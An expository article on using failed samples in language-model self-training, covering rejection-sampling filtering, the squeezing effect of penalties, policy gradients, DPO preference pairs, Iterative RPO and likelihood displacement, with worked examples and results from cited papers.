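# Using failed samples in self-training instead of discarding them

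## How self-training by filtering works and what it discards

Self-training is a way to improve a language model by training it on text it has written. In the most common form, researchers give the model problems with known answers, have it write several solutions to each, discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. This requires no new human-written solutions. It works best for mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check the answers. It also discards a lot of text that took computation to generate, sometimes nearly all of it on a hard problem. Researchers are increasingly studying whether these discarded solutions, called failed samples, could be useful in training.

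Two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, recur throughout this research. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps to solve. MATH is harder. Its 7,500 training problems come from high-school competitions, and people rated the difficulty of each from level 1 to level 5.

### The loop

In each round, the model writes k solutions to every problem in a set. It samples each token (a word or a piece of one) from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, so the solutions differ. A checker then labels each solution right or wrong. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs a set of test cases for code. The researchers add the correct solutions to a training set and discard the rest. They then fine-tune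 the model on that set, and the improved model writes k new solutions to every problem.

Filtering needs only a checker, which is a fixed rule, such as a comparison of two numbers. A verifier is a trained model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct, even without a known answer. Papers often use "verifier" for both, which causes confusion because a trained model makes errors of judgement that a comparison of two numbers does not.

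The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a problem x and a kept solution y with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

averaged over all the kept solutions. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the token that actually came next. Making the loss smaller means making each token of the kept solution more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.25 adds about 1.4, so the push is strongest where the solution took an improbable turn.

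The loss has no term for failed solutions, so filtering makes a wrong continuation less likely only by making a correct one at the same point more likely. Token probabilities at each position sum to one, so any probability the chosen token gains is lost by the other tokens. The loss doesn't distinguish wrong tokens from good alternatives, so both lose probability in the same way.

### Four versions from 2022 and 2023

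The loop in this form comes from a handful of papers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, a name that many later papers use for filtering in general. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) ran a version called ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) began outside mathematics, ranking chat replies with a reward model, which is trained to score how well a reply matches human preferences.

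| Method | Samples per problem | What it keeps | Which model it fine-tunes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | 1, always taking the most probable token | The sample, if correct | The original model, afresh each round | Until accuracy levels off |
| RFT (2023) | 100 | Correct samples, minus near-duplicates | The original model | 1 |
| ReST-EM (2023) | 32 on MATH, 64 on code | At most 10 correct samples | The original model, afresh each round | A few |
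| RAFT (2023) | 8, 16 or 32 | The single top-ranked sample | The current model, continued | About 10 to 18 |

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied RAFT to mathematics, replacing its reward model with a right-or-wrong label and keeping the correct samples. This form of filtering was still a competitive baseline in 2025.

Going back to the original model each round limits overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared this on code with continuing from the previous round's model. Accuracy on the training task was similar, but restarting gave a model that did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. On MATH, three ordinary rounds reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times the samples reached 40.3%. On code, which had about a third as many training problems, the second round made test results worse. Singh and colleagues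 left out the STaR step in which the model retries a failed problem with the correct answer as a hint, because in early experiments it produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting a model with a hidden part. Here the hidden part is the reasoning between problem and answer. In each round the ideal training data would follow the distribution

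$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failure. That is the model's own output with the wrong solutions cut out and the remainder scaled up to fill the space, and sampling followed by discarding produces exactly such data. So a round can only make commoner what the model already writes some of the time. Zelikman and colleagues reach the same place from reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected number of correct answers contains the same factor of 1 or 0, and a failed sample has its whole contribution multiplied by zero.

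### Two correct answers out of eight

In an invented example, the task is to work out what a customer pays for 18 pencils when a pack of three costs $2 and the shop takes 25% off the total. The correct solution is 18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs, then 6 × $2 = $12 before the discount, then $12 − $3 = $9 after it.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and two end in the correct answer, 9. Three end in 3 because they stop after working out the discount, two end in 12 because they leave out the discount, and one ends in 27 because it charges $2 for every single pencil. The success rate is 25%, so filtering keeps two solutions for training and discards six. A wrong solution takes as much computing as a right one of the same length, so about three-quarters of the computing used to sample this problem produced nothing that training will use.

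With a success rate of p, the model needs an average of 1/p samples for each solution kept. That is four samples for the pencil problem and 20 for a problem it solves 5% of the time. At 5%, a batch of eight samples contains no correct solution about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the problem then drops out of the round.

The same arithmetic skews the training data toward easy problems. Suppose the model samples eight solutions to each of three problems: an easy one with a 90% success rate, the pencil problem, and a hard one with a 5% success rate. On average, the kept set holds 7.2 solutions to the easy problem, 2 to the pencil problem and 0.4 to the hard one. The easy problem supplies 75% of the data and the hard one about 4%, even though the model has the least left to learn from the easy problem. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient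 Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, attribute this imbalance to giving every problem the same number of samples.

In real datasets, filtering tilts the samples toward easier problems. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined a popular set of filtered solutions to the MATH training problems, written by GPT-3.5. Level 5 problems, the hardest, are the largest group in MATH, but 51.1% of them had no correct solution in the filtered set, and they supplied only 10.5% of its samples. The tilt is milder on GSM8K, where most problems are easy for the models concerned. Many of the missing MATH problems were probably solvable. With more than 100 tries per problem, a model of seven billion parameters found at least one correct answer for 90% of a 500-problem sample from MATH's test set.

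Repeating the loop skews the training data further toward easy problems. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tracked five rounds of self-training in models that reason about images as well as text. Their original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the self-generated data the easiest level made up just over half and the hardest had almost vanished. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took a growing share, and those it solved one time in four dropped out. Drawing more samples per problem helped only at first. The model with 16 samples per problem led the one with 4 by 3.89 points after the first round but trailed it by 0.39 after the fifth.

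ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the data, but it adds nothing for a problem with no correct sample. Tong and colleagues keep sampling until every problem has a set number of correct solutions, 40 in one version, or until they reach a limit. This balances the data but produces many more failures, because 40 correct solutions at a 5% success rate take about 800 samples, of which 760 are wrong.

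In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on a large problem set. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%, with mixed results on the rest. Harder problems tended to produce a wider variety of wrong answers (the correlation between error rate and variety was 0.55), so the failures usually include more than one kind of mistake. On some problems, though, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which Deng and colleagues read as a systematic misunderstanding.

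Correct samples can be redundant too. In the RFT experiments, LLaMA-7B produced about 53 correct solutions per GSM8K problem out of 100, but only about 5 had distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model produced about 89 correct solutions but fewer than 3 distinct ones, and training on them did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the number of correct ones.

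### One label for a whole solution

A checker gives a single label to a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long, and the loss then weights every token in a kept solution equally. In the pencil problem, a solution that divided the 18 pencils by the $2 price would also get 9. The checker would accept it, and training would make that senseless division more probable.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use the term "false positive" for a solution that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Their human annotators looked for calculation errors, skipped steps and misused theorems. False positives are much more common on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers in *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on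 GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are built from olympiad-level problems. Filtering already yields too few solutions to hard problems, and the ones it keeps are also the least reliable.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a small model's false positives into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Another is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after confused working that does not lead to it. Memorized answers may partly explain these steps. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. Larger models also produced false positives. On 32 problems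 where the small model had been right only through faulty reasoning, GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 among 27. These problems were deliberately selected to be troublesome, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Filtering also makes the opposite error of discarding correct steps, which gets less attention. The three solutions that ended in 3 had the correct number of packs, full price and discount, and lacked only a subtraction, but filtering discards them entirely. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes any solution, whatever its final answer, as a mixture of correct and incorrect steps, and argues that a model can learn from the correct steps in a failed solution.

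The six failed pencil solutions could be used in training in several ways. The most direct is to give each a negative weight, where filtering gives it zero, so that training lowers its probability. Training can also pair a failure with one of the two correct solutions, which allows twelve pairs, and raise the probability of the correct one relative to the other. A finer approach finds the step that went wrong and corrects it without penalising the sound steps before it. All eight solutions with their labels can train a verifier, which then picks the most promising of several new answers. The failed text can also become something to imitate or repair, for instance in a training example where the answer of 3 is followed by a note that a subtraction is missing and then by the correct answer, 9.

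## What happens when training lowers the probability of a failed answer

When training makes a failed sample less probable, other answers gain the probability it loses. Most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely, whether or not they are correct. Sometimes the correct answer loses probability as well.

### One penalty on one answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that each answer is a single token. An answer i with logit zᵢ then has the probability

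$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a wrong answer B, the logarithm of this is

$$\log p_B = z_B - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative is 1 − p_B with respect to B's own logit, and −pⱼ with respect to the logit of any other answer j. To lower log p_B, training moves every logit the opposite way, multiplied by a step size η:

$$\Delta z_B = -\eta\,(1 - p_B), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j$$

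B's logit falls, and every other answer's logit rises in proportion to that answer's current probability. Likely answers gain more probability because their logits rise more and because the rise multiplies a larger starting probability.

The table shows two invented cases with a step size of 1. In both, A is correct, B and C are wrong, and training penalises B.

| | A (correct) | B (wrong, penalised) | C (wrong) |
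|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Case 1, after | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Case 2, before | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Case 2, after | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

In case 1, B's probability falls by 0.20, and nearly all of that goes to the other wrong answer. A step of the same size that raised log p_A instead would take the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.30. Penalising B raises A's probability much less because it doesn't indicate which of the remaining answers is right. If the eight pencil solutions reflect the model's probabilities, penalising the answer 3 would raise the probabilities of the correct 9 and the incorrect 12 by the same amount, since both start at 25%.

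Case 2 is worse. B has almost no probability to lose, but the penalty still raises C's logit by 0.89 and A's by only 0.10. C's probability rises by 0.06, and most of that comes from A, the correct answer, which loses half its probability even though its logit rises.

For a small step, an answer j other than B gains probability only if

$$p_j > \sum_k p_k^2 - p_B$$

The right-hand side is −0.08 in case 1, so every answer except B gains. In case 2 it is 0.79, and only C exceeds it, so only C gains. The sum of squares is large when one answer has most of the probability, so a penalty is most likely to lower the probability of the correct answer when the model is confident in a wrong answer and the penalty falls on a different answer that it hardly ever gives.

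A step size of 1 is large. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of the correct answer in case 2 falls only to 0.093, but training takes many steps.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this movement of probability toward the model's top answer the squeezing effect. It proves that, for a single softmax layer with fixed inputs, the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains some. Whether the remaining answers gain or lose depends on the starting probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for the effect. The penalised answer's probability is a fraction, which shrinks if its numerator falls or its denominator grows, and raising the largest logit is the quickest way to make the denominator grow.

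Ren and Sutherland penalised single classes in a toy classifier with 50 classes. When every class started near 0.02, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then started from a model that was confident in classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes, and a language model usually chooses among more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and proposes shrinking the training step when the penalised answer is already unlikely.

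The experiments on language models used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland took 5,000 training examples from each of two chat datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they also prepared replies that were not used in training, such as rephrasings of both replies and the preferred reply with its words shuffled. They tracked the log-probability of each kind of reply during training.

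Almost everything Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely under DPO, eventually including the preferred replies. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the preferred replies' fall in probability to preference pairs whose two replies are similar. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland built a sequence from the model's most probable token at each position, given the preferred reply up to that point. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, while ordinary SFT raised the preferred reply's log-probability from −130 to −90. Such a sequence need not make sense as text, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the top tokens may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

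If the damage comes from penalising unlikely replies, making the rejected replies more likely first should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies, followed by the usual DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the results with those of the standard procedure. Before DPO, the new version was slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons according to each judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude. This is the best evidence that squeezing does practical harm, though it comes from one small model and one chat dataset. The method may suit failed mathematics solutions less well, because SFT would teach the errors in them, whereas rejected chat replies are often decent. Ren also warns against imitating rejected text with harmful content.

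Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) refine the theory in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that penalties enlarge the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. When they trained a three-class toy model on class 0 and then penalised class 1, classes 1 and 2 both lost probability and only class 0 gained. A modified update that corrects for the curvature reduced this effect, and it also stopped the most confident replies from gaining probability in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that take images as well as text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose gradients stay too large.

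Adding a correct answer to the update can cancel the squeezing. If training raises A and lowers B by equal steps at the same position, the terms in pⱼ drop out, and only the logits of A and B change. But two written solutions soon diverge, and their tokens then follow different text, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, using 16 tokens and random sequences. Training on positive sequences alone made its predictions flatter, while training on equal numbers of positive and negative sequences made them more peaked.

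### Fresh samples and the policy gradient

The rejected replies in the DPO experiments came from a fixed dataset, and many were replies the model was unlikely to write. Training on text from an earlier or different model is called off-policy. On-policy training uses fresh samples from the current model, so it penalises a wrong answer only as often as the model gives it. In case 2, a hundred fresh samples would include about 89 of C, 10 of A and 1 of B, so training would often penalise C and rarely apply the harmful penalty to B.

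Reinforcement learning makes this precise. If an answer y earns the reward r(y), the model's average reward is

$$J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$$

The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) \,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm based on it, samples answers, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure, REINFORCE is the same as filtering out failures, with fresh samples at every update.

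Putting in the softmax derivatives, the average push on the logit of answer i is pᵢ(rᵢ − J). In case 1, rewards of 1 and 0 make J equal to 0.10, and the pushes on A, B and C are

$$(0.09,\; -0.05,\; -0.04)$$

Now suppose that a failure earns −1 instead of 0. J becomes −0.80, and the pushes are

$$(0.18,\; -0.10,\; -0.08)$$

They have exactly doubled, and their direction is the same. This holds for any probabilities, and for whole solutions as well as single tokens. The second reward is twice the first minus 1. Doubling a reward doubles the gradient, and subtracting a constant has no effect on average, because

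$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A constant subtracted from the reward in this way is called a baseline.

The penalties give the right direction even without any correct samples. When weighted by how often each answer appears, penalties on B change the three logits by (0.05, −0.25, 0.20), and penalties on C change them by (0.04, 0.20, −0.24). Each raises the other wrong answer's logit, but these effects largely cancel, and the sum is again (0.09, −0.05, −0.04). The correct answer also gains in case 2, where frequent penalties on C more than make up for the rare ones on B.

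With unlimited fresh samples, penalising failures as well as rewarding correct answers doesn't change the direction of the training update. It only doubles the step, which a higher learning rate would also do. If failures are useful, it must be because real training has limited samples, reuses old ones, or has more detailed labels than right and wrong.

When a small batch contains no correct answers, its failures can still provide a training signal. In case 1, 43% of batches of eight have no correct answer, so filtering cannot use them. If the eight failures split between B and C in their usual ratio of five to four, penalising them raises A's logit by an average of 0.10 per sample. This works well because there are only three possible answers. A real problem has a huge number of wrong answers, and penalising a few of them also raises the logits of the others.

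Training on failures can also make the gradient less noisy, depending on the baseline. A baseline of b gives correct samples a weight of 1 − b and failures a weight of −b. When correct answers are as rare as in case 1, a small penalty on failures reduces the noise, but a large one increases it. The variance of the gradient from a single sample in that case, summed over the three logits, is 0.110 with no baseline, 0.091 with a baseline of 0.1 (the success rate), and 0.133 with a baseline of 0.5, which is equivalent to rewards of 1 and −1 at half the scale.

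Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, uses the average reward of all the samples for the same problem as its baseline. It subtracts this average from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two correct pencil solutions out of eight, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and −1. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem drops out of the update, as it does under filtering.

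In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct samples and another only on its failures, using eight fresh samples for each MATH training problem. The two objectives should be equivalent on average, since raising the total probability of correct answers lowers the total probability of wrong ones. With limited samples, however, the models came out quite different. Training on correct samples quickly reduced entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, while training on failures kept it close to its original level. Both models solved about 75% of the MATH test problems on a single try. With 256 tries per problem, the model trained on failures solved 96.9% at least once and the other 91.2%.

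Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to how each update changes the probability of answers that were not sampled. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of correct solutions the model did not sample, and filtering does the same. With unlimited samples, those other solutions would have been rewarded too. A penalty lowers the probability of one continuation and raises the others in proportion to their current probability, which preserves more variety. The training also split each batch into several updates, so the later updates used samples from a slightly earlier version of the model.

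Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a less favourable view of penalties in *SPS*. They argue that squeezing also happens in GRPO and limits pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@128 on the AIME 2025 competition problems did not improve steadily as training continued. This is consistent with squeezing, but equally consistent with the loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues got from rewarding correct samples alone. The remedy in *SPS* alternates GRPO with phases in which the model imitates its own less likely samples, including failures. On BRUMO, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.33%, 10 points higher than with GRPO. Such disputes are hard to settle from the softmax derivation alone, because it describes one update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large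 Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that the effect of a penalty may change over a run as it interacts with training on correct examples.

Reusing samples saves computation but removes the guarantee that the penalties balance. Once the model has changed, stored samples no longer appear in proportion to its current probabilities. Training can keep penalizing a stored failure after the model has almost stopped producing it (case 2), and because log p has no lower bound, the penalty can grow without limit. Ren and Sutherland note that proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, avoids large penalties on answers that are already unlikely.

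More detailed labels help because failed and correct solutions often share steps. Ren took 40 MATH problems with eight samples each and compared one GRPO update with an update that ignored the failures. On most problems, the correct solutions gained more probability when the update ignored the failures. Many tokens in the failures also belonged to correct solutions, and GRPO penalised them along with the mistakes. Over many samples, the rewards and penalties on a shared step should tend to cancel, but a label for each step would avoid the unnecessary penalty. Step labels can also correct errors that more sampling cannot, such as the one in the pencil solution, which reaches 9 by dividing 18 by the $2 price.

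## Preference pairs built from correct and incorrect samples

Pairing a failed sample with a correct solution to the same problem shows which answer should become more likely as the failure becomes less likely. Most work on such pairs builds on DPO, a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They designed it for human preferences between two replies, but it works the same way when a checker picks the better reply.

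### The DPO loss

For a problem x, let y_w be a correct solution (the winner) and y_l a failed one (the loser). The change that training has made to the log-probability of any solution y is

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The DPO loss compares this change for the two solutions:

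$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The constant β, often 0.1, scales the difference between the two changes, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose every solution has a reward r(x, y), and training should maximise the average reward minus β times the model's distance from the reference model. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible model is then

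$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each solution. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l). Z(x) is the same for both solutions, so it cancels in the subtraction. The negative logarithm of the resulting probability is the DPO loss. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

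Human raters sometimes disagree, so a finite difference in reward fits their choices best. A checker always ranks the correct solution higher, so increasing the difference always lowers the loss.

The gradient shows what a single update does. Writing r̂ for the implied reward without the Z term,

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

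The bracketed term raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with equal weight on each. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales both changes. It starts at one half, because the model and its reference are initially identical, and shrinks as r̂_w rises above r̂_l. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

With β = 0.1, the loss for any pair starts at log 2, or 0.693. The table shows three invented outcomes of training.

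| | Change in winner's log-probability | Change in loser's log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner rises, loser falls | +5 | −5 | 0.313 |
| Only the loser falls | 0 | −10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 0.313 |

The loss depends only on the gap, so it is the same in all three cases. In the third, though, the correct solution is about 148 times less likely than before.

### Making pairs from one problem's samples

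If c of a problem's k samples are correct, pairing each correct sample with each incorrect one gives c(k − c) pairs. The pencil problem has two correct solutions out of eight, so it gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. Some of these pair a solution with the correct answer of 9 with one that stops at the $3 discount, and others pair it with the one that charges $2 for every pencil. A problem whose samples are all correct or all incorrect gives no pairs.

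Pairing, like filtering, gets nothing from a problem the model always fails. It also leaves out problems the model always solves, which filtering keeps, and this shifts the data toward harder problems. At a success rate of p, eight samples allow 56p(1 − p) pairs on average. The three problems used earlier, with success rates of 90%, 25% and 5%, would allow 5.0, 10.5 and 2.7 pairs. The easy problem would supply 28% of the pairs, compared with 75% of the filtered solutions, and the hard one would supply 15%, compared with 4%.

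Researchers usually cap the number of pairs per problem, since using all 12 pairs for the pencil problem would include each correct solution six times. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces from images taken before and after each action. It draws five responses per input and keeps at most two wrong ones, pairing each with a correct one. Its 880 training inputs produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs.

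Problems with no failures can still yield pairs if something other than the checker ranks the correct solutions. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took 2,302 GSM8K problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved on every try, paired the best and worst solutions to each, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Test accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5% when a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, ranked the solutions. With random rankings, accuracy was 67.7%, so the gain came from the ranking and not from DPO training itself. When the small model ranked its own solutions, accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

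### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known experiment with correct and incorrect pairs comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their method, Iterative RPO, repeats the self-training loop but replaces fine-tuning on correct solutions with a modified DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

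The added term is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner, divided by the winner's length in tokens. The experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.1. In each round, the model from the previous round generates the samples and is both the starting point for training and the reference model.

On GSM8K, the researchers started from Llama-2-70B-chat and drew 30 solutions per problem. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one. They then made ten pairs per problem by going through the correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, restarting either list when it ran out. Without a human solution, the pencil problem's two correct and six incorrect solutions would give only six different pairs among the ten, with one correct solution paired with the first, third and fifth failures and the other with the rest. Each round used about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.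 In the last two rounds, the researchers sampled at a higher temperature, which makes output more random, hoping to still get enough wrong answers.

They also tested the method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
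| DPO without the added term | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the winners | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on only the correct samples is one round of STaR, or filtering, so the fairest comparison is with round 1 of Iterative RPO, which used the same correct samples. Adding the incorrect samples raised the score by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.9 on MATH. Iterative RPO's lead on GSM8K grew to 16 points after four rounds, but this overstates what the incorrect samples contributed because filtering was run for only one round.

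More data did not explain the gains. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% from a second round. Doubling the data for STaR gave 66.9%. Each round added less than the one before. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model stopped giving wrong answers to many of the questions.

Pang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the winners raised the losers' log-probabilities too, until they were close to those of the winners. The loss used in filtering doesn't reveal this weakness. The losers probably became more likely because they share so much text with the winners. In the pencil problem, imitating a correct solution makes "6 packs" and "$12 before the discount" more likely, and both steps also appear in the solutions that end in 12. Iterative RPO raised the winners' probabilities and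 lowered the losers', which Pang and colleagues suggest may explain its lead.

Llama 2 was weak at mathematics by current standards, and a method that helps a model with 12.5% accuracy on MATH may do less for a strong one.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Without the added term, the probability of the winners in the GSM8K experiment fell during DPO training, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduced the name "likelihood displacement" for this drop in the winners' average log-probability as the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop in log-probability on test data.

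The DPO loss permits this, as the table of three outcomes shows, but does not explain why it happens. In the earlier softmax arithmetic, raising one answer and lowering another by equal steps left every other logit unchanged. Real networks share parameters between answers. To get the logit of a token z, the model multiplies a vector W_z, which belongs to that token, by a vector h, which represents the text so far. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, and each token's logit then changes in proportion to

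$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose the token vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (0, 2). The logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" rises by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 4. The first component, which "No" and "Never" share, cancels out, and "Yes" gains the most despite having the opposite meaning. DPO also changes the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No", so the outcome depends on the relative size of the two effects.

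*Unintentional Unalignment* reports this case. When the model OLMo-1B was trained on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

For longer answers, the theory leads to a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the vectors h over all positions in the winner and the loser, then

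$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The researchers sorted chat pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Training made the preferred responses more likely in low-scoring groups and less likely in high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops in probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

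Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to answers as good as the winner, as may often happen in chat. It is more dangerous when most alternatives are bad. In a safety experiment from the same paper, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. In most pairs, both replies were refusals, and the probability they lost went to harmful replies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that mathematics has a similar problem, because few of the possible answers are correct. This fits the MATH results above, where DPO without the added term did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

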